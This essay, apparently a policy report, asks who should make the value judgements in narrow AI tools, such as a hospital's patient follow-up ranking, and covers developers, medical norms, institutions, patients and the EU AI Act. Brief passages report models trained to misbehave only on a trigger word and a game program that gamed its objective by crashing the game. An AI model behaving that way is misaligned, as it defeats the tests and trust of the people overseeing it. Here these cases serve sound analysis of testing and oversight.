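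How much a profession's norms can help depends on whether the profession has settled the question. If a guideline says that patients with a certain blood result need a scan within two weeks, the hospital can supply the guideline and check whether the assistant follows it. But Chandak's cases use a common medical ethics framework that deliberately leaves its four principles unranked, so telling the assistant to "follow medical ethics" doesn't help with the psychiatric patient. The hospital could write its own ranking, or tell the assistant to present both options and leave the choice to a doctor. Either would probably be better than unknowingly inheriting a supplier's ranking, but each is a value judgement that the medical profession couldn't have made for the hospital.

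### When is a restricted general model narrow?

Lee, Chandak and Basu all tested general models, not finished medical products, so a hospital can't infer its own assistant's priorities from their results. It could find out more by running the assistant on the same 200 patient records twice, using a different general model each time, and showing doctors the answers that differ. If the doctors agree that one answer is a mistake, the difference is technical. If they think both answers are defensible but would still treat the patient differently, choosing a model builds a value judgement into the tool.

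An assistant that only copies the admission date from a record into a form would probably pass this test. The underlying general model could still write poems, but its priorities have almost no way of affecting the date. As long as the restrictions hold, it is fair to call this tool narrow in much the same sense as LeCun's digit reader. An assistant that advises on palliative care also counts as narrow by the usual definition, because it has one bounded job. But it is narrow only in its subject, and that is no reason to expect it to avoid moral disagreement.

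The hospital should run its tests in the format that staff will use. Betley and colleagues found more misaligned answers when the format of a question resembled the training data, and they also trained models to misbehave only when a particular word appeared. A few questions in a chat window could miss both problems. The hospital also needs to repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model, since an update could change how the assistant describes the man who turned down dialysis even if the hospital has not changed the instructions.

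## Who should make the value judgements that remain?

After the hospital's staff have used records and tests to answer every question they can about the follow-up tool, they still have to decide whether to phone the patients in most danger or those whom a call would help most. They also have to decide how many wasted calls one avoided emergency is worth. If nobody makes these choices deliberately, the default settings will determine them.

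The developers, the medical profession, the hospital, the patients and lawmakers all have some claim to make them.

### The developers

Developers already make many of these judgements, because they have to turn a vague aim such as "need" into an exact target. They also know which alternatives the data would support.

COMPAS, the reoffending score, shows the weakness of this arrangement. In *Why Value Judgements Should Not Be Automated*, Nyrup, Whittlestone and Cave accept that its unequal false positive rates might be justifiable as a consequence of calibration. They see a deeper problem in the fact that nobody stated the judgement openly until journalists had tested the scores.

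Even when developers choose openly and sensibly, people can object that nobody gave them the authority to make these choices. A higher court can overrule a judge, and a board can replace a hospital manager, but a defendant has no similar way to hold an engineer at a software company accountable.

### Judgements that nobody made

Writing for a 2019 British review of AI in public services, Nyrup, Whittlestone and Cave proposed that public bodies follow the rule "Do not automate value judgements". Under this rule, AI systems should not make or substantially contribute to decisions that depend on controversial value judgements without human oversight. People with the relevant responsibility should also make those judgements explicit and approve them.

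Their argument starts from the fact that reasonable people disagree about ethics. Elections, public consultations and courts exist partly to produce decisions that people can accept as legitimate even when they disagree with them. Public officials therefore have a duty to act on value judgements reached through such institutions, but a program can easily apply judgements that were not reached this way.

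For example, a police force might use a program to send officers wherever they are most likely to make arrests that lead to convictions. Fraud is hard to detect and prosecute, so the program may direct officers towards street crime. A force that follows it is treating the neglect of fraud as acceptable, although its officers see only a map. Similarly, a hospital system that maximises overall health might move resources from seriously ill patients to people with milder illnesses, who are easier to cure. That judgement can enter the system without anyone programming it, because nobody thought to rule it out.

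The rule allows a tool to apply a judgement that people have already made and approved, so it is less strict than it sounds. But it also requires more than putting a person at the end of the process. The nurse who reads the list of sixty names each month can't oversee the hospital's interpretation of "need", because the list doesn't show it.

### What can disclosure reveal?

The philosopher Rune Nyrup has since examined how much openness about values can achieve, and he distinguishes two forms. Retrospective value transparency means disclosing which values motivated or influenced a choice that developers have already made, for example by saying that they wanted to save money. Prospective value transparency means explaining how relying on the tool is likely to affect things people care about, and which values would justify relying on it. An example is a warning that the tool will miss most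 patients with sparse records, which a patient can use without knowing anyone's motives.

Retrospective disclosure works well for problem formulation. If developers define a good employee as one who sells a lot, they can say why they chose sales and what they gave up by ignoring teamwork. A reader can then see what the company has decided to value, even if the developers never thought of the choice as a value judgement.

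Disclosure is less useful for inductive risk. It helps when developers publish the penalties they set for misses and false alarms. But the makers of the American tool for selecting patients for extra care could have honestly reported why they chose to predict spending, perhaps because the data were plentiful, without knowing that this put Black patients at a disadvantage. Obermeyer and colleagues needed separate data on patients' health to find the problem.

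Retrospective disclosure helps least with specification gaming, where a system meets its stated objective without serving the objective's purpose. Nyrup mentions a game-playing program that learned to crash the game just before it lost, and a skin-cancer classifier that learned that malignant lesions were more likely to appear in photographs with a ruler. The developers hadn't thought of these strategies, so they couldn't have disclosed them in advance.

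Something similar could happen at the hospital if the engineer labels patients who die at home as 0 because they never came back. The tool may then learn that dying patients are low-risk and leave them off the list. Even if she published all her reasons for predicting readmission, readers wouldn't learn about this problem from them.

Prospective transparency would reveal the problem if somebody tests the tool on such patients before nurses rely on it. This is difficult because people use machine learning to find patterns they hadn't noticed, and the same ability makes its effects hard to foresee. Officials can confirm that a system follows its stated values only if they know which cases to check, and understanding why the tool gives dying patients low scores would help them find those cases. This counts against the claim by Nyrup and colleagues, in the 2019 evidence, that officials no longer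 need to explain why a system's predictions are reliable if they make its values fully explicit and confirm that it follows them.

### Which values may influence a tool?

Disclosing a value doesn't make it acceptable. An engineer could disclose that she set the threshold to please the finance director, but that would still be a bad reason for choosing it. Once people stop trying to keep values out of a tool altogether, they need a way to tell legitimate influences from illegitimate ones.

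*Demarcating value demarcation in ML* sorts the possible tests for legitimate influence by what they examine. Some examine the value itself, so fairness may influence a tool but racism may not. Others examine the consequences, and many engineers implicitly use such a test when they accept any influence that doesn't harm performance. Douglas looks at the role a value plays, which is why she doesn't count the harm of a mistake as evidence. A choice might also be legitimate because it meets the expectations of the people who rely on it, or because the whole research system behind it meets certain conditions.

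These tests can give different answers. Suppose the finance director wants fewer readmissions only because the hospital pays fines for them, and the resulting tool helps frail patients as much as any alternative would. His influence did no harm if we judge it by its consequences, but someone who thinks money should never affect who gets care will still object to it.

The article proposes judging such tests by whether they lead to tools that are adequate for their purpose in a particular setting. An accurate model may still be inadequate if it doesn't suit its users or their working circumstances. This requirement rules out the view that good performance excuses everything, and it counts against applying one fairness formula everywhere. For instance, requiring equal rates of positive diagnoses in two groups makes little sense if the disease is more common in one of them.

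But people can't judge whether a tool is adequate until they agree on its purpose, and the two nurses would each call a different list adequate. The article accepts that people sometimes have to define a purpose more clearly or reject it, but doesn't settle who has the authority to do so.

### Do professional standards suffice?

In medicine, the profession is the obvious authority. Doctors train for years, share guidelines, and can lose their licences for serious misconduct. If their professional standards covered every choice in building a medical tool, its developers could follow them, and the profession would be responsible for any value judgements in those standards.

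This describes some choices well. For example, a hospital that adopts the definitions Krause's retina specialists agreed on does not need to decide again where moderate damage ends and severe damage begins.

Medical regulators rely on this kind of expertise. In guidance revised in 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks companies whose software detects abnormalities in radiology images to explain the source of their reference standard, the set of answers they treat as correct. The source might be biopsies, later examinations or doctors' readings of the images. If a company uses doctors' readings, it should report how many doctors took part, how well qualified they were and how it combined their answers.

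The FDA's guidance isn't binding, and it doesn't prescribe one way of combining the graders' answers. A company could propose a majority vote or unanimity, as long as it could justify the choice to the FDA. The profession supplies the graders, but the company still has to judge which mistakes are worse.

Professional standards conflict when a profession recognises several values without ranking them, as in Chandak's case of the psychiatric patient. Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, use comparisons with bioethics to argue that agreeing on principles is only a starting point.

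Medical guidelines leave other questions open, such as how many hours of nurses' time this hospital should spend to avoid one emergency. Many narrow tools also serve trades without comparable standards, as CarCorp's team found when it had to define a good lead. Software developers have some professional guidance, but it tends to be general. The Committee on Standards in Public Life's *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards*, which collects the evidence sent to the 2019 review, includes a draft list of skills from BCS, the British professional body for computing. According to the draft, a competent AI practitioner is aware of unfair bias and considers it, but that won't help her choose between equal false positive rates and equal predictive values.

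Doctors don't necessarily want to decide alone either. In the same collection, the Royal College of Physicians reports a survey answered by members from 19 specialties. 68% of respondents used AI to calculate risk or prognosis, and 84% were concerned about the accuracy of its advice and an apparent lack of testing. The college wanted companies to develop tools with typical doctors and patients, chosen at random, and not with experts in informatics.

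The claim that professional standards suffice is therefore right about what counts as severe retinopathy, but wrong about who should get the nurses' time.

### The institution that uses the tool

A hospital or police force could make the remaining judgements itself, because it already sets policy, controls the budget and has to answer for the results.

Police forces must decide how many people they are willing to wrongly label high-risk to identify more of those who are dangerous. Jamie Grace, a law lecturer, told the Committee on Standards in Public Life that police leaders should be open about how they strike this balance. He gave the example of the West Midlands, where the police and crime commissioner, an elected official, had set up an independent ethics committee to examine the force's data projects. The committee, of which Grace was a member, had already scrutinised a proposed tool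 for managing offenders.

Kent Police used a program that recommended whether to investigate reported crimes. Specialist officers made the final decision, but in 2018 Grace found no clear information about the program on the force's website. A victim whose case the police had dropped would have struggled to find out what part the program played.

The main objection to leaving judgements to institutions is that institutions have their own interests, and outsiders may be unable to check their decisions. Institutions also tend to write broad principles. Greater Manchester Combined Authority's *Guiding Values for the Use of Automated Decision-Making Systems* calls for technology that treats people differently only when there is "a valid reason", which doesn't settle the disagreement between the two nurses because each thinks she has one.

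Some public bodies can't say what they have bought. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism asked 40 authorities for records of digital services, not all of them AI, that they had bought from particular companies through a government marketplace. Nine supplied some account of how they made their choices, and 13 refused the request entirely. Evans, in *Lord Evans letter to departments and public bodies on AI*, asked public bodies how they allocate responsibility for their systems and how people can challenge decisions, which a body without purchase records would have trouble answering.

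### The people affected

Patients have to live with the results, and they know things about being ill that managers and engineers may not. Friedman's value-sensitive design is meant to take account of what such people value while designers can still change the product.

Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, describe three kinds of investigation used in value sensitive design. Conceptual investigations cover what the relevant values mean and how they might conflict. In empirical investigations, designers find out what the affected people value and how they understand those values. Technical investigations cover how existing technology affects the values and how a new design could support them. Designers can move back and forth between the three.

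The redesign of the American system for allocating kidneys from dead donors shows what participants can change, though it wasn't a formal exercise in value-sensitive design. David Robinson describes it in *Voices in the Code* (2022). The old system relied heavily on waiting time. In the 2000s, a committee of mainly transplant professionals considered ranking patients largely by a statistical estimate of how many extra years a transplant would give them. The nurse who wanted to phone the patients whom a call would help most held a similar view.

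At a public meeting in 2007, patients and others objected that the formula would be unfair to older people, and the committee eventually dropped it. In 2011 it proposed giving most kidneys to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. That plan failed too, after federal officials pointed to the law against age discrimination.

The system that began in 2014 is a compromise. The 20% of kidneys likely to last longest go first to the 20% of adult patients likely to live longest after a transplant. Waiting time still counts heavily for everyone else, and it now runs from the start of dialysis even if a patient joined the list years later. This change particularly helped Black patients, whose doctors had often referred them late.

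The public's objections helped to limit how much predicted benefit could count, though the outcome also reflected critics' complaints that the original formula was complicated and not very accurate. Participants were arguing about real alternatives, because researchers had simulated who would get kidneys under different rules.

The process took about a decade, and the people who take part may not speak for those who are too ill or too busy to do so. Umbrello and van de Poel warn that participants may fail to express important values and that designers may overlook whole groups. Starting from a fixed list of values can fill some of these gaps, but the list may omit what matters most in a particular case. Some participants' values may also not deserve to influence the design, as when neighbours want a tool to keep a minority out.

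A machine learning system can lose the values in its original design as it learns from new data, so Umbrello and van de Poel want designers to keep monitoring a tool throughout its life and to redesign it when necessary. If the hospital retrains its tool every year, asking patients once before the launch won't be enough.

### The law

Lawmakers have a democratic mandate and can bind companies that would rather not cooperate. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies systems largely by their intended purpose, the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The Act bans some practices and places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These include AI in products that need an independent safety assessment, such as many medical devices. They also include systems for listed purposes, such as ranking job applicants, scoring people's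 creditworthiness, deciding who is eligible for public healthcare and helping police assess the risk of reoffending.

Many of these tools are very narrow. A program that only ranks job applicants is normally high-risk under the Act. A chatbot doesn't become high-risk by discussing abortion, although makers of general-purpose models have separate duties. The Act exempts some listed systems that perform a "narrow procedural task", such as sorting incoming documents, but not systems that profile people. A tool that ranks patients by their health records almost certainly profiles them.

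Providers of high-risk systems must use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. They must manage how they label the data, state their assumptions about what the data measure, and look for biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination. Under these rules, the makers of the American extra-care tool would have had to state their assumption that spending is a measure of need, and somebody might have questioned it.

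These duties don't apply yet. The listed systems were due to comply from August 2026, but an amending law entered into force on 27 July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). It moved the deadline to 2 December 2027 for the listed systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The main objection to relying on the law is that it leaves many value judgements open. Greenstein, Papapetrou and Mochaourab point out that a legal framework may list many values for developers to build in, although promoting one often weakens another. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) write in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* that recent regulation requires providers to make enough effort to detect and reduce bias, but doesn't specify how.

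Ceccon and colleagues also tested which faults in data matter most. Using seven datasets on subjects such as income, reoffending and skin disease, they removed some or all of a disadvantaged group's examples from the training data, changed some of the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and varied how easily the other data revealed who belonged to the group. They then tested the resulting models on unaltered data. Missing examples led to less discrimination than researchers usually assume, but biased labels could lead to far more when the other data revealed who belonged to the group. A provider that only checked whether each group had enough patients in its data could therefore miss the more serious fault.

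*Hard choices in artificial intelligence* (Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) notes that the original proposal for the Act let providers develop precise technical solutions at their own discretion. To that extent, the proposal left the judgement to developers.

### Choices that no specification settles

Many researchers treat human values as unknown quantities that a system could learn by observing what people do. Dobbe and colleagues argue that this assumes there is already an answer to learn. If a community has never agreed on a standard, modelling its members' behaviour more precisely won't create one.

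They borrow the idea of a hard choice from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In a hard choice, the options are comparable in importance but so different in kind that neither is better, and they aren't equal. Suppose a manager is torn between the two nurses' rankings. A small improvement to one, such as preventing one more readmission a year, would settle the matter if the rankings were exactly equal, but the manager would probably still be torn.

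Chang was writing about one person's decision. Dobbe and colleagues apply the idea to groups with different interests and unequal power, which makes the choice political. They want developers to create ways for people to object at every stage, starting with how the problem is defined. Including more people can make a decision more legitimate but also harder to reach. Once a tool is in use, people need to be able to propose changes (voice) or withdraw (exit). Exit does little for a discharged patient, because withdrawing from the ranking won't get him a call. Dobbe and colleagues say that not building a model should remain an option if people keep rejecting what it takes into account.

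This is a good account of how the hospital should hear objections, but it doesn't cover when the hospital has heard enough. The nurses can make sixty calls this month. Abandoning the tool wouldn't avoid the judgement either, because they would still have to choose whom to phone.

The hospital seems best placed to have the final say over how its nurses spend their time, because it can decide before the calls are due and people know whom to blame. Its doctors can estimate what a call prevents, and the law can rule out some answers, as it did with matching kidneys by age. Patients, including some the tool left out, should have a say both before the decision and after the first results. The developers can help most by showing the managers what they are choosing between. They could give them two lists of sixty names, one for each nurse's idea of need, and ask which patients they are prepared to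 leave off.
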